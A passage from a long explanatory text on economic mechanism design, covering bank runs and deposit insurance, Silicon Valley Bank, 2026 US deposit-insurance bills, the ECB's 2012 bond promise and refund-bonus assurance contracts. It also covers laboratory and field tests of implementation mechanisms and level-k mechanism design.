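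Diamond points out that a run needs a trigger nearly everyone sees. A newspaper story can cause a run even if many readers know the story is false, because they expect others to act on it. A bank would be wise to have a lobby large enough to keep queues off the street, where passers-by may mistake them for a run.

### Two ways to remove the run

The bank could announce that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask and then suspend withdrawals. It will then keep enough of the asset to pay the rest 1.81 later, however many people queue. A patient depositor who joins the queue gets either 1.28 now or 1.81 later, so he can't gain by running, and the bank never has to turn anyone away.

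With deposit insurance, the government instead promises to make up any shortfall, so everyone gets the 1.28 or 1.81 they were due. A patient depositor again does better by waiting, whatever the others do. Only the 25 withdraw, so the bank can pay everyone and the insurance costs nothing.

The promise works only if people believe the insurer has the money. If it could raise only 10, the bank and the insurer could together pay 85 people in a full run, and anyone who waited would still get nothing. The insurer needs just over 28 to ensure that waiting always pays more than 1.28. Diamond argues that governments have an advantage because they can raise taxes when they need to. A private insurer might fail in the same run, or would have to hold so much cash that the financial system could no longer fund long-term investments with deposits that people can withdraw at any time.

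### When nobody knows how many people need money

In the example, the bank would know at the 26th withdrawal that someone is running. But real banks can't be sure how many customers need cash. A little uncertainty does no harm, since the bank could allow 56 withdrawals and still leave 1.29 for each person who waits. But suppose 70 people might really need their money. If the bank pays them all, those who wait get only 0.69 each, so patient depositors have a reason to run. If it stops at 56, 14 people go without money they urgently need.

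Insurance protects those 14 but is no longer free. If 70 people need cash, the insurer owes about 34 to those who waited, even though nobody panicked.

The authorities may also be unwilling to suspend withdrawals. In a full run, only about 6 of the first 25 people in the queue would have urgent needs, so a freeze after them would hurt about 19 others with urgent needs. A kind government would want to let withdrawals continue. *Bank Runs and Institutions* (Ennis and Keister, 2009) finds that a complete freeze is typically not the efficient response once a run has begun, because it badly hurts some people. Depositors who expect the government to allow further withdrawals have more reason to run, and if they expect it to allow more than 31, they do better by running.

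Diamond prefers an insurance law to such case-by-case decisions because a law commits the government beforehand.

### Paying depositors to report a run

Economists have also asked whether a better deposit contract could prevent runs without outside money. *Preventing bank runs* (Andolfatto, Nosal and Sultanum, 2017) describes the earlier attempts. In 2003, Edward Green and Ping Lin studied a bank that serves depositors one at a time and pays less as more of them withdraw. Each depositor knows his place in the queue. The last depositor has nobody behind him whose withdrawal could hurt him, so he waits unless he needs the money now. The depositor before him can count on that and does the same, and the same reasoning applies to each depositor back to the front of the queue. The best contract therefore has no run equilibrium.

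James Peck and Karl Shell showed in the same year that this can fail if depositors don't know their place in line, because the reasoning then has no starting point. They also changed the depositors' preferences so that a patient depositor was only just willing to wait. In their example, the best direct mechanism, which only asks people whether they need money now, also has a second equilibrium in which depositors run.

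Andolfatto and colleagues solve this problem by adding a message, much as the manager did when she let Nina object. With Diamond's numbers, depositors would have three choices:

- **Withdraw.** He gets 1.28 now. If someone ahead of him has reported a run, he gets nothing, now or later.
- **Report a run.** He gets nothing now and 1.29 later, and the bank stops paying everyone behind him. If someone has already reported a run, he gets only 0.01.
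- **Wait.** He gets an equal share of whatever is left later.

Two rounds of iterated dominance rule out a run. A patient depositor always does better by reporting a run than by withdrawing, since he gets 0.01 more and doesn't mind the delay, so only depositors with urgent needs withdraw. Once patient depositors know this, they expect at least 1.81 from waiting, because any report stops early payments and leaves more of the asset to grow. Reporting pays at most 1.29, so nobody reports and the bank never stops paying.

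In the general model, the number of people with urgent needs is random, and the early payment depends on the messages so far. The proof works if *ρR* > 1, where *R* is the asset's return and *ρ* is the weight on a patient depositor's utility relative to an impatient one's. Diamond and Dybvig made the same assumption. The condition isn't necessary, and Andolfatto and colleagues found no case in which their mechanism failed, though they searched only banks with two or three depositors. The bank has to give patient depositors a slightly stronger reason to wait than the ideal contract would, but the difference can be arbitrarily small.

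The mechanism requires much less reasoning from depositors than the hundred rounds of the Abreu–Matsushima example, but it requires a very firm commitment from the bank. After a single report, the bank must refuse people with urgent needs, and Ennis and Keister expect that a benevolent authority would not do this. Andolfatto and colleagues assume commitment, but conjecture that a sufficiently patient bank serving successive generations could manage without it. The bank could also stop paying because of a mistake. If each of the 75 patient depositors had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a run by accident, this would happen 53 per cent of the time. Someone who wanted to damage the bank could do so with one false report.

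### Insured banks take more risk

The model assumes that the bank's asset is safe. If the bank can choose its risks, insurance may encourage it to take bigger ones, a problem economists call moral hazard. Chicago Booth's *Bank runs aren't madness* explains that the bank knows a risky investment won't cause a run.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 1.80 for each unit it lends. A safe loan returns 2, while a risky one returns 3 half the time and nothing otherwise. The shareholders keep 0.20 from the safe loan but an average of 0.60 from the risky one, even though the risky loan returns only 1.50 on average. Uninsured depositors would refuse to fund the risky loan on these terms, but insured depositors don't care which loan the bank makes, because the insurer pays them the 1.80 if the risky loan fails.

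In *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (2002), Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance was associated with a higher risk of banking crises, especially where institutions were weak. Countries with shaky banks may be quicker to introduce insurance, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu (2014) later studied 96 countries. They found that generous safety nets were associated with riskier banks in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, but that banks in countries with deposit insurance were safer during the crisis.

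Governments usually respond by supervising banks and capping the insurance. Keister studies another remedy, a tax on banks' short-term debts, and finds that it can make the system more stable and improve the allocation of resources.

### Silicon Valley Bank

A cap on coverage leaves large depositors with a reason to run. But in Diamond's example, the government doesn't have to insure everyone. If it fully insures 43 of the 75 patient depositors, the others can't withdraw enough to make running worthwhile, so they stay too. If it insures fewer than 43, a run is possible.

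Silicon Valley Bank was far below any such threshold. It mostly served technology start-ups. About 94 per cent of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 limit set by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), according to Newsmax's *Raising FDIC Insurance Cap Would Help Smaller Banks Compete* (2026), an opinion column in favour of a higher limit. The bank had put most of its money into government-backed securities, whose market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. By the next morning they had asked for about $100 billion more, and regulators closed the bank.

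Two days later the government guaranteed all the deposits, including those above the limit, but this came too late to prevent the run. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion, and charged banks a special assessment to cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. Large depositors at other banks may now have less reason to check how safe their bank is, but they still can't be certain of a rescue.

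The Newsmax column suggests that the bank might have survived with a higher limit. That is plausible, but the bank's securities really had lost value, so the run wasn't pure panic, as it is in the model. The model doesn't explain some other runs well either. The Cato Institute cites the argument that Americans in 1933 emptied banks they considered sound because they expected the new president to devalue the dollar and wanted gold instead. A guarantee in dollars couldn't have reassured depositors who feared devaluation.

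### American reform in 2026

In March 2026, senators introduced a bill that would give the FDIC six months to choose a new insurance limit, between $250,000 and $5 million, for some accounts that pay no interest, a type businesses often use for payroll. Mueller (2026), in *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance bill*, reports that an earlier version went up to $10 million and that big banks called it "a solution in search of a problem". Community banks welcomed it because customers already assume the government would rescue a big bank. Jealous, in *A "Main Street" Bank Bill That Would Really Hurt Main Street*, objects that banks would have to pay for the extra cover and would lend less, although the bill would exempt banks with less than $10 billion from the higher costs for ten years.

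Members of the House introduced a companion bill and three others on the same day. One would set up emergency guarantees for these accounts, and another would only require a study (ABA Banking Journal, *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills*, 2026). The limit was still $250,000 in September, when Wack (2026) reported in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* that a group of community banks planned to insure larger deposits themselves. Sceptics pointed to the spotty record of private schemes, which fits Diamond's argument about insurers without the power to tax.

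Congress has made it easier to get around the insurance limit through reciprocal deposit networks, in which banks divide large deposits among themselves so that each piece stays within the limit. A company with $5 million can be fully insured if 20 banks each hold $250,000 of it, and the company still deals with only one bank. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act relaxed the rules on how many such deposits a bank may hold, according to the National Law Review's *Reciprocal Deposits, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*. More large depositors can therefore be covered without a change in the official limit.

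### The European Central Bank's promise in 2012

Governments can also suffer runs, because investors' beliefs about whether a government will default can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a government has to borrow 100 to repay old debts and can raise at most 106 in taxes next year. If investors trust it and charge 3 per cent interest, it will owe 103 and can pay. If they fear default and charge 8 per cent, it will owe 108 and can't pay.

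Many economists thought Spain and Italy were in this position in 2012. In July the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB announced that it would buy the bonds of troubled countries without a fixed limit, if they accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. It never bought any bonds under the scheme, but Spain's ten-year borrowing cost fell from above 7 per cent in July to just over 5 per cent by the end of the year.

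This was close to an ideal guarantee, one that costs nothing. A central bank can create money, so investors had little reason to doubt that it could pay, though opponents challenged its legal right to do so in court. The conditions limited moral hazard. But such a promise costs nothing only if investors' fear is the sole reason the government might default. If the government in the example could raise just 90, it would default even at 3 per cent, and a central bank that bought its bonds would share the loss.

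### Assurance contracts

A guarantee can also help people start something together. Suppose ten residents could each pay 10 towards a playground that costs 100 and is worth 15 to each of them. Under an ordinary assurance contract, which many crowdfunding sites use, they get their pledges back if the total is below 100. All ten pledging is an equilibrium, but so is nobody pledging, since a single pledge would not fund the playground.

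In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying contributors a bonus if the project fails. Suppose the organiser promises a bonus of 1. If the other nine residents pledge, a resident gains 5 by joining them. If any of them doesn't, the project fails and she gains 1 by having pledged. Pledging is now a dominant strategy, so the residents get their playground and the organiser pays no bonuses.

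The design works less well if the project doesn't need every resident to pledge. If eight pledges of 12.50 are enough, there is still no equilibrium in which nobody pledges, but each resident would like to be one of the two who use the playground for free. The organiser also has to know how much each resident values the playground. If all ten pledges are needed and one resident refuses because the playground is worth only 8 to them, the organiser owes the other nine their bonuses.

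Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested such bonuses in laboratory fundraising campaigns and published the results in 2021. Bonuses could raise the success rate by half or more. Offering them only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone, and cost less. Some campaigns still failed, so a real organiser, unlike the one in the example, should expect to pay some bonuses.

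## Laboratory and field tests with people

In experiments, people's behaviour has departed further from theory under mechanisms more elaborate than refund bonuses. Some of these mechanisms work only if people follow a long chain of reasoning, and others only if people accept a penalty without retaliating. Because the experimenters recorded every move, they could often tell which assumption had failed.

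### Do more slices help?

In 1993 Sefton and Yavaş tested Glazer and Rosenthal's doubts about the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism. They used the same game, in which the designer wants the players to choose blue although red pays both of them twice as much. Ninety students at Pennsylvania State University played 14 times for money, with a new partner each time. A third submitted lists of 4 choices, a third lists of 8 and a third lists of 12. The fine for the earliest red was 90.

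With 4 slices, a red match is worth 120, more than the fine, so many equilibria remain. With 8 or 12 slices, it is worth 60 or 40, so everyone should play all blue. But the reverse happened. With 4 slices, nearly everyone eventually played all blue, and only one list in 30 contained a red in the last round. With 8 or 12 slices, only about one list in 30 was all blue over the last seven rounds.

Almost every list began with blue and switched to red once. The switch came after three or four blues on average, whether the list had 4, 8 or 12 positions. Sefton and Yavaş interpret this to mean that people carry out about four rounds of iterated dominance and then stop, so a longer list leaves more positions for red.

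This count of rounds is only a rough guide. With 4 slices there is no dominance argument, because the best reply to any list is an identical list. Subjects who played four blues there must have had some other reason, perhaps dislike of the fine. Their choice cost them money, since a pair playing all blue earned 240 each, while a pair playing all red would have kept 390 each after the fine.

In 1994 Sefton and Yavaş ran a second experiment with another 90 students and a version of the stag hunt, where blue was the better but riskier equilibrium. The fine was 160. All-blue lists made up 43 per cent of the total with 4 slices and 38 per cent with 12. With 8 slices they fell from 11 out of 30 in the first round to none in the last. Going from 8 slices to 12 helped, as the theory predicts, but neither did better than 4 slices, for which the theory guarantees no particular outcome.

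Abreu and Matsushima suggested that a designer could explain the mechanism to the players. The experimenters did not do this, partly because subjects might have taken an explanation as a hint about what to do. An explanation would probably work better in the stag hunt, where the designer can truthfully tell players that the fine will help them earn the most and that they will never have to pay it. In the red and blue game, she would have to persuade them to follow an argument that halves their earnings.

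### Taking turns instead

Glazer and Rubinstein argued that a sequential game could guide players through the reasoning. *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* (Katok, Sefton and Yavas, 2002) tested this idea with 174 business students. The payoffs followed the same pattern as in the red and blue game, with 200 for each match on the focal action and 100 for each match on the action the designer wanted, divided over ten slices. The fine was 50.

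About half the subjects submitted their lists at the same time as their partners. The others took turns, choice by choice, and saw everything their partner had done so far. This sequential version, by Jacob Glazer and Motty Perry, fines the last player to choose the unwanted action. The player with the final move therefore avoids that action on that move. The other player can predict this, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first.

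| | Simultaneous lists | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Games with the predicted outcome, all 14 paid rounds** | 15% | 10% |
| **Games with the predicted outcome, last round** | 30% | 18% |
| **Strategies that were not dominated** | 95% | 98% (second movers) |

The simultaneous version did slightly better on most measures than the version in which players took turns, but the differences were usually not statistically significant. Results also varied widely between groups. In one simultaneous session no game reached the predicted outcome, while in another 37 per cent did.

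Subjects began by making three or four of the choices the designer wanted per list, much as in the earlier experiment, but here the number kept rising. By the last round they made most of the choices the designer wanted. Katok and colleagues suggest that people adjust towards better replies to what past opponents have done. They also cite an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton in which the mechanism worked better in a stag hunt when the same two people kept playing each other.

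### A test of Maskin's mechanism

Antonio Cabrales, Gary Charness and Luis Corchón tested a version of Maskin's mechanism in *An Experiment on Nash Implementation* (2003). Subjects played in groups of three, with new groups each time. There were three states and three outcomes. Subjects had only three numbers to choose from, so the contest over the highest number was finite.

The groups reached the desired outcome in a large majority of cases. A comprehension test built into the experiment indicated that most subjects understood their choices. Results improved when the experimenters added a fine for subjects who dissented when the rules gave them no reason to.

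Maskin's design has a better record than the sliced mechanism, although it has the worse reputation among theorists. It probably did better partly because it requires less reasoning. A subject who expects the other two to tell the truth only has to see that he can't gain by dissenting. But the experiment doesn't resolve Jackson's objection. A contest with three numbers has mixed equilibria, and Cabrales and his co-authors list these among the possible causes of the failures, along with attitudes to risk and opportunities for collusion.

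### Buyers who fear an unjustified challenge

Sequential mechanisms like Moore and Repullo's need only a few steps of reasoning. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested one such mechanism with 348 students at the University of Melbourne. Each student stayed a buyer or a seller throughout, and played ten rounds with perfect information and ten with slightly unreliable information.

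The item was worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, who announced one of these values. If the seller accepted the announcement, he bought the item for half the announced value. If she challenged it, he paid a fine of 25 and was offered the item for 25 if he had announced 20, or for 75 if he had announced 70. If he bought it, the seller received both the price and the fine. If he refused, there was no trade and she also paid 25. The seller could challenge either announcement, although she had nothing to gain from challenging 70, whereas in the earlier example a claim of high quality ended the game.

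With perfect information, the last two stages worked almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93 per cent of lies and only 4 per cent of honest claims of "70". Buyers accepted over 90 per cent of counter-offers after a lie and refused all of them after an honest "70". Yet buyers told the truth only 69 per cent of the time when the item was worth 70, compared with 97 per cent when it was worth 20.

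To find out why, the experimenters ran longer sessions with 90 new subjects and paid buyers for accurate estimates of how often sellers would challenge. Buyers put the chance of a challenge at 30 per cent after an honest "70" and 59 per cent after a lie. The true figures were 9 and 85 per cent. The table shows what a buyer with a good item could expect if he responded to any challenge in the way that paid him best:

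| | Seller accepts | Seller challenges | Average, by buyers' estimates | Average, by true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer says "70"** | 35 | −25 | 17 | 30 |
| **Buyer says "20"** | 60 | 20 | 37 | 26 |

The average buyer expected to earn much more by lying, although honesty actually paid slightly more. With these payoffs, a little distrust is enough to make lying the better choice. A buyer who thinks the seller will challenge more than one honest claim in four should lie even if he is certain the seller will catch him, because a lie still leaves him with 20.

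Experience didn't always correct this mistake, because a buyer who always lies never finds out what would happen if he told the truth. About a quarter of the buyers in the longer sessions lied in every one of the last ten rounds, and they accounted for nearly two thirds of all lies.

Many honest buyers held the same pessimistic beliefs. In 73 per cent of the cases where a buyer told the truth, his own estimates implied that he would have earned more by lying. Aghion and colleagues conclude that much of the honesty came from the subjects' dislike of lying, which supports designs that rely on this preference. The exact share is less certain because small errors in measuring beliefs could change it.

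A further test showed that fear of challenges caused buyers to lie. The experimenters took away the seller's right to challenge a claim of "70" and ran the mechanism with 82 new subjects. In the second half of these sessions, buyers with a good item told the truth 93 per cent of the time when information was perfect. This shorter mechanism is enough when only one party's preferences depend on the state. If both parties' preferences do, the designer may need the extra challenges that led buyers to lie.

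### Small doubts about the item's value

In the rounds with unreliable information, each player saw a ball drawn from a container, and its colour indicated the item's value. With 5 per cent noise, 19 of the 20 balls had the right colour. A player could therefore be almost sure of the value, but not certain that the other player had seen the same colour.

Among buyers who saw the colour for 70, the share who told the truth fell from 69 per cent without noise to 54 per cent with 5 per cent noise and 48 per cent with 10 per cent noise. In a separate experiment with 1 per cent noise, buyers lied about as often as they did with 5 per cent. Buyers didn't lie less often with practice. Noise still reduced honesty when sellers couldn't challenge "70". In the second half of those sessions, buyers told the truth 73 per cent of the time with 10 per cent noise, compared with 93 per cent without noise.

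These results agree with the 2012 theorem that small doubts can break such mechanisms, though the reason differs slightly from the one in the theory. Suppose a buyer sees the colour for 20 and says "20", and the seller challenges him. If he thinks the seller saw the other colour, the item is equally likely to be worth 20 or 70. Its average value is then 45, so he should buy it at the counter-offer price of 25. Sellers can therefore gain by challenging honest claims of "20". They did so in about a fifth of cases with 5 or 10 per cent noise, and in under 5 per cent of cases without noise.

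In the equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues consider most relevant, however, purely selfish buyers never understate a good item. Aghion and colleagues explain the extra lies by assuming that some buyers will give up money to punish a seller who challenges them. Such buyers refuse more counter-offers, which makes sellers more cautious about challenging and lies safer. The data fit this only in part, because sellers still challenged at least 85 per cent of lies. Buyers again expected sellers to challenge their lies far less often than sellers would have.

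### Challenges that provoke revenge

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that revenge could wreck the mechanism even when everyone knew the item's value. In their experiment, a seller first chose between high effort, which cost 120 and made the item worth 260 to the buyer, and low effort, which cost 30 and made it worth 120. The buyer then announced a value from 100 to 300, in steps of 20. The online appendix (2021) gives the prices, from which the payoffs for an item worth 260 follow (leaving out the seller's cost of effort):

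| | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer says "260", no challenge** | 70 | 190 |
| **Buyer says "240", no challenge** | 85 | 175 |
| **Buyer says "240", seller challenges, buyer accepts counter-offer** | −235 | 495 |
| **Buyer says "240", seller challenges, buyer refuses counter-offer** | −250 | −250 |

By the time the buyer answers the counter-offer, he has already lost his fine of 250. Refusing costs him another 15 and costs the seller 745, so he gives up about two cents for each dollar she loses. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), an earlier version of the paper by Fehr and his co-authors, reports that buyers refused about 80 per cent of counter-offers.

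A seller who expects the buyer to refuse four times out of five does better by accepting the lie, which gives her 175, than by challenging it, which gives her −101 on average. Sellers challenged a claim of "240" only 18 per cent of the time after high effort. Buyers told small lies in 54 per cent of cases after high effort and 61 per cent after low effort. Sellers had less to gain from a good item if buyers understated its value, and they chose high effort only 57 per cent of the time.

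Buyers also partly misjudged the odds. Most correctly thought a challenge to "240" was unlikely. But the lie gained them only 15 if it succeeded and lost them over 300 if it failed, so even an 18 per cent risk of a challenge made it a bad bet, unless sellers challenged honest claims nearly as often.

Revenge was much more expensive in the Melbourne experiment on distrust. A buyer who refused a counter-offer after lying gave up 45 to make the seller lose 75, or 60 cents for each dollar the seller lost, and few buyers did so. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates from Fehr and his co-authors' data that people will pay between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's money after a justified challenge. A designer would therefore want revenge to cost more than that. This isn't always possible, because the counter-offer must lie between the value the buyer claimed and the next value up.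 When possible values are close together, a buyer who told a small lie can gain very little by accepting the counter-offer, so refusing it is cheap.

### Attempts at repair

The experimenters first lowered the price by 20 for every claim. This doesn't change what a selfish buyer should say, but it gives an honest buyer more to lose from a challenge. With 52 new subjects, small lies after high effort fell from 54 to 16 per cent, and sellers challenged a claim of "240" more than half the time. But only 46 per cent of claims after high effort were right, because many buyers now overstated the value to avoid a challenge. Buyers still refused 80 per cent of counter-offers after justified challenges.

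The conflicts were expensive at first. Together, a buyer and seller could earn 90 without the mechanism and up to 140 with it. Pairs using it lost 8 on average in the first five rounds and earned 98 on average in the last five. When subjects could then choose whether to keep the mechanism, only 35 per cent of pairs kept it.

Smaller fines worked no better. Fehr and colleagues reduced them as far as seemed comfortably possible while preserving the incentives for selfish players, hoping that buyers would take a challenge less personally. Buyers still refused 65 per cent of counter-offers after small lies. Other buyers understated by very large amounts and then accepted the counter-offer, which makes sense if they expected a challenge whatever they said. Buyers told the truth only 34.5 per cent of the time, and 36 per cent of pairs kept the mechanism.

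The third repair used the sellers' anger. In the new mechanism, buyer and seller announce the value at the same time. If they agree, their announcement sets the price. If they disagree, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge the buyer.

Suppose the fines are still 250 and she is sure the buyer will refuse the counter-offer. Under the first mechanism, challenging "240" costs her 425 and the buyer 335, so she must be willing to pay $1.27 for each dollar he loses. Under the new one, she has already lost her fine, so challenging costs her only another 175, or 52 cents for each dollar he loses. She has also just lost money because of his lie. A buyer who foresees this has more reason to tell the truth.

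Fehr and colleagues report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency with this design. It makes honesty an equilibrium in more cases, but their appendix shows that it can also add a dishonest equilibrium. For some levels of vindictiveness, every equilibrium of the original mechanism is honest, while the new mechanism also has one in which buyer and seller both understate the value.

Chen, Holden and colleagues tested their simultaneous report mechanism in the same 2023 paper that introduced it. They found that it was good at getting people to tell the truth, both when they had perfect information and when they had small doubts about the item's value. It also led to efficient investment when both buyer and seller had to invest beforehand.

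One advantage of their design is that the buyer needs less faith in the seller. With the payoffs in the earlier example, a buyer with a good item should be honest if he thinks the seller is at least 61 per cent likely to be honest. The Melbourne buyers put the chance of an unjustified challenge at 30 per cent, and a buyer who thought a false report from the seller equally likely would still tell the truth.

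### Telling the causes apart

Confusion contributed to these failures, but it can't explain most of them. Subjects in the experiment by Katok and colleagues had to pass a quiz before they began, and they rarely played dominated strategies. Most mistakes in these experiments also had a clear direction. For example, buyers in the revenge experiment refused offers they should have accepted, but random mistakes would also have led them to accept many offers they should have refused.

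In the sliced mechanism, it is harder to tell whether a player reasons only a few steps ahead or distrusts her partner. A player who understands all 12 rounds of the argument, but expects her partner to switch to red after four blues, will switch after five. Her list then looks like that of someone who can think only five steps ahead, but explaining the mechanism to her alone would not change her choices.

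Experiments with the three-stage mechanism distinguish more clearly between an inability to reason backward and a fear of being challenged. In the Melbourne experiment, subjects handled the challenge and the counter-offer well, so the lies at the first stage were not due to a general inability to reason backward. Lying fell sharply when the seller lost the power to make the challenge that buyers feared.

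One objection is that real parties to a contract would not be strangers. Eric Maskin suggested to the Melbourne experimenters that people who design a mechanism together would discuss how to play it, which might calm their fears. The experiments didn't test this. Discussion seems more likely to reduce distrust than vindictiveness, since a buyer who promises to accept a justified penalty may still be angry when it is imposed.

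### Ranking taxpayers in Lima

Divide and conquer is the method of ranking agents so that each can count on those before him. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (2024), by Samuel Kapon, Lucia Del Carpio and Sylvain Chassang, reports a field test of the method on 13,432 property taxpayers. The researchers worked with a district of Lima, Peru.

When a tax office can pursue only some of the people who don't pay, there may be two equilibria. Suppose 100 people each owe 100, and the office can pursue 20 of them. Anyone it pursues must pay the tax plus 100 in penalties and costs, while non-payers it doesn't pursue pay nothing. A taxpayer prefers to pay at once if the chance of pursuit is above one half.

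If the office picks its targets at random from those who haven't paid, the result depends on what people expect. When everyone else pays, a single delinquent is certain to be caught, so he pays too. When nobody else pays, his risk of being caught is only 20 per cent, so he waits, because he expects to lose 40 by waiting and 100 by paying. High compliance and mass delinquency are therefore both equilibria under the same laws and staff.

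Now suppose the office publishes a ranking and pursues delinquents from the top. The first 20 people are certain to be caught if they don't pay, whatever anyone else does, so they pay. The next 20 can predict this and know the office will have time to pursue them, so they pay too. Repeating this reasoning covers all 100 people in five steps, so mass delinquency is no longer an equilibrium.

Kapon and his co-authors used a scheme called prioritized iterative enforcement, which doesn't rely on taxpayers to work through such a chain. The office threatens a small batch of people, few enough that it can carry out the threats. As they pay, it uses the freed capacity to threaten the next batch. Each taxpayer only has to believe the letter addressed to him. The office ranks first those who should bring in the most money for the enforcement capacity they use.

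They estimate that the scheme raises tax revenue by roughly 10 per cent for the same number of collection actions. Holding the number of actions fixed matters because an office could also collect more by sending more threats.

The gain is useful but far smaller than the jump from mass delinquency to full compliance in the example. Real taxpayers may be short of cash or slow to respond, and each one who doesn't pay ties up capacity that the office needs for the next batch. Higher revenue alone also doesn't prove that the scheme removed a bad equilibrium. Some of the gain could come from aiming threats at people who owe more or respond more readily, which would raise revenue even if there had been only one equilibrium.

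The same three economists studied the reasoning more directly in the laboratory, in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2020). They varied whether subjects were told how many others had complied. In theory, this should make no difference in a large group, because people in equilibrium already predict one another's behaviour correctly. In the experiment, giving each subject individual information brought play much closer to the equilibrium. Subjects who could see that those ahead of them had complied didn't have to rely on trust.

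## Agents who reason only a few steps or learn by trial

Laboratory subjects rarely reason through many steps, so theorists have also studied mechanisms for people who think only a few steps ahead, make arbitrary mistakes, or adjust to what happened last time.

### Level-k reasoning

A level-k model begins with a guess about how people would play on instinct, such as choosing at random or telling the truth. This instinctive play is called the anchor, or level 0. A level-1 player gives a best reply to the anchor, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2017), levels 2 and 3 were the most common.

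The manager's original rule for Nina and Omar had a good equilibrium and a bad one in which both always say "hard". If each worker starts by assuming that the other is honest, honesty is the best reply at level 1 and therefore at every higher level. The bad equilibrium still exists, but neither worker reasons their way to it. If each instead assumes that the other will toss a coin to decide what to say, a worker who finds the job easy expects 2.5 from saying so and 4 from saying "hard". Every level-1 worker therefore says "hard", and so does everyone who reasons further.

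Nina's right to object removes the bad equilibrium. If each worker starts by assuming the other picks a message at random, both are honest from level 2 upwards. But a level-1 Nina who finds the work easy expects 4.25 from objecting and 4 from saying "hard", so she objects, and one of the two ends up working alone.

De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, require a mechanism to give the right outcome at every combination of levels from 1 to some limit *K* ≥ 2. They prove that a social choice function can meet this standard only if it is incentive compatible, even if the designer can choose the anchor. In the proof, a level-2 agent faces level-1 agents. The mechanism must work for this combination, so his own strategy gives him the right outcome, *f*(*t*). If he acted as another type would, he would get the outcome meant for that type. His strategy is a best reply,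 so he can't prefer that outcome on average. If the lie could change the outcome, he must strictly prefer his own, since otherwise lying would also be a best reply.

This slightly strengthened incentive compatibility is also sufficient if the anchor is honesty. The designer asks agents for their types and applies *f*, and honesty is then the best reply at every level. She needs neither Bayesian monotonicity nor an integer game, because the anchor determines which equilibrium agents play.

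A double auction shows how limited reasoning might seem to free the designer from incentive constraints. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the anchor is a random price. A level-1 buyer then bids 2/3 of his value, and a level-1 seller asks for 1/3 plus 2/3 of her cost. A buyer with a value of 0.5 bids 1/3 and almost never trades. He would do better by bidding 0.5, as a buyer with a value of 0.75 does, but he doesn't know this because he expects random prices. The resulting rule therefore isn't incentive compatible, but it depends on both traders being at level 1. At level 2 the same buyer bids 4/9, which changes when he trades and what he pays.

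De Clippel and colleagues also have a mechanism for random anchors, which applies when types are independent and each agent's preferences depend only on his own type. In one version, each agent reports a type and a number between −1 and 1. If the number is 0, the designer uses the reported type. Otherwise, the designer replaces it with a type drawn at random in the true proportions. A level-1 agent expects the others' numbers to be random, so he expects the designer to replace their reports. On average, this gives him the same outcome as if they were honest, so he reports his type honestly and picks 0 to make his report count. A level-2 agent expects others to do this and does the same. The mechanism could fail if people think 0 is a natural number to pick, and De Clippel and colleagues warn that anchors may change with the mechanism.

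Level-k reasoning makes it easier to cope with small errors in the designer's model. Oury and Tercieux showed that a mechanism whose good equilibrium survives such errors must achieve full implementation, but de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2023), in *Continuous level-k mechanism design*, find that level-k play gives this robustness with almost no extra requirements. This may be because someone who reasons only three steps never reaches doubts at the tenth step, such as those in the earlier chain of workers, where each had doubts about more remote beliefs than the last.

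Some goals are easier to achieve when agents reason only a few steps. *Mechanism design with level-k types* finds that efficient trade between a buyer and a seller is always possible under level-k implementation but often impossible in Bayesian equilibrium. One likely reason is that efficiency determines who should get the object but not the price. De Clippel and colleagues give an example in which incentive compatibility is no longer necessary because the designer accepts more than one rule.

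### Choices that don't follow a ranking

Level-k players still have stable preferences. *Behavioral Implementation* (de Clippel 2014) drops this assumption and lets people's choices depend on what else is available. Suppose Alice picks gas when the authority offers her gas or oil. If it adds an overpriced version of oil, the ordinary oil looks like a bargain and she may pick that instead, in which case no single ranking of the fuels could explain both choices.

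Maskin monotonicity uses rankings, but its proof needs only the menu of outcomes that each agent can reach by changing his own message. The new condition uses these menus directly. For each state θ, the designer must be able to assign every agent a menu such that:

- in state θ, *f*(θ) is on every agent's menu and each of them picks it, and
- in any state θ′ where *f*(θ′) ≠ *f*(θ), at least one agent picks something else from the same menu.

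If people do have rankings, this is Maskin monotonicity again. Otherwise the designer may have to choose the menus carefully. Suppose the overpriced oil sways Alice only in state 2. Her choice from a menu of gas and oil can't distinguish the states, but her choice from a menu that also contains the overpriced oil can.

The revelation principle can also fail, because it relies on removing messages that nobody sends in equilibrium. Removing them doesn't affect the choices of people with fixed rankings, but it may change what Alice picks.

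### Agents who may do anything

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, allows up to *k* agents to be faulty, meaning they may act in any way. Neither the designer nor the other agents know which agents are faulty, how many of them are faulty or what they will do. In a fault-tolerant equilibrium, each non-faulty agent's strategy must be a best reply whoever the faulty agents are and whatever they do. The outcome must also be acceptable despite their behaviour.

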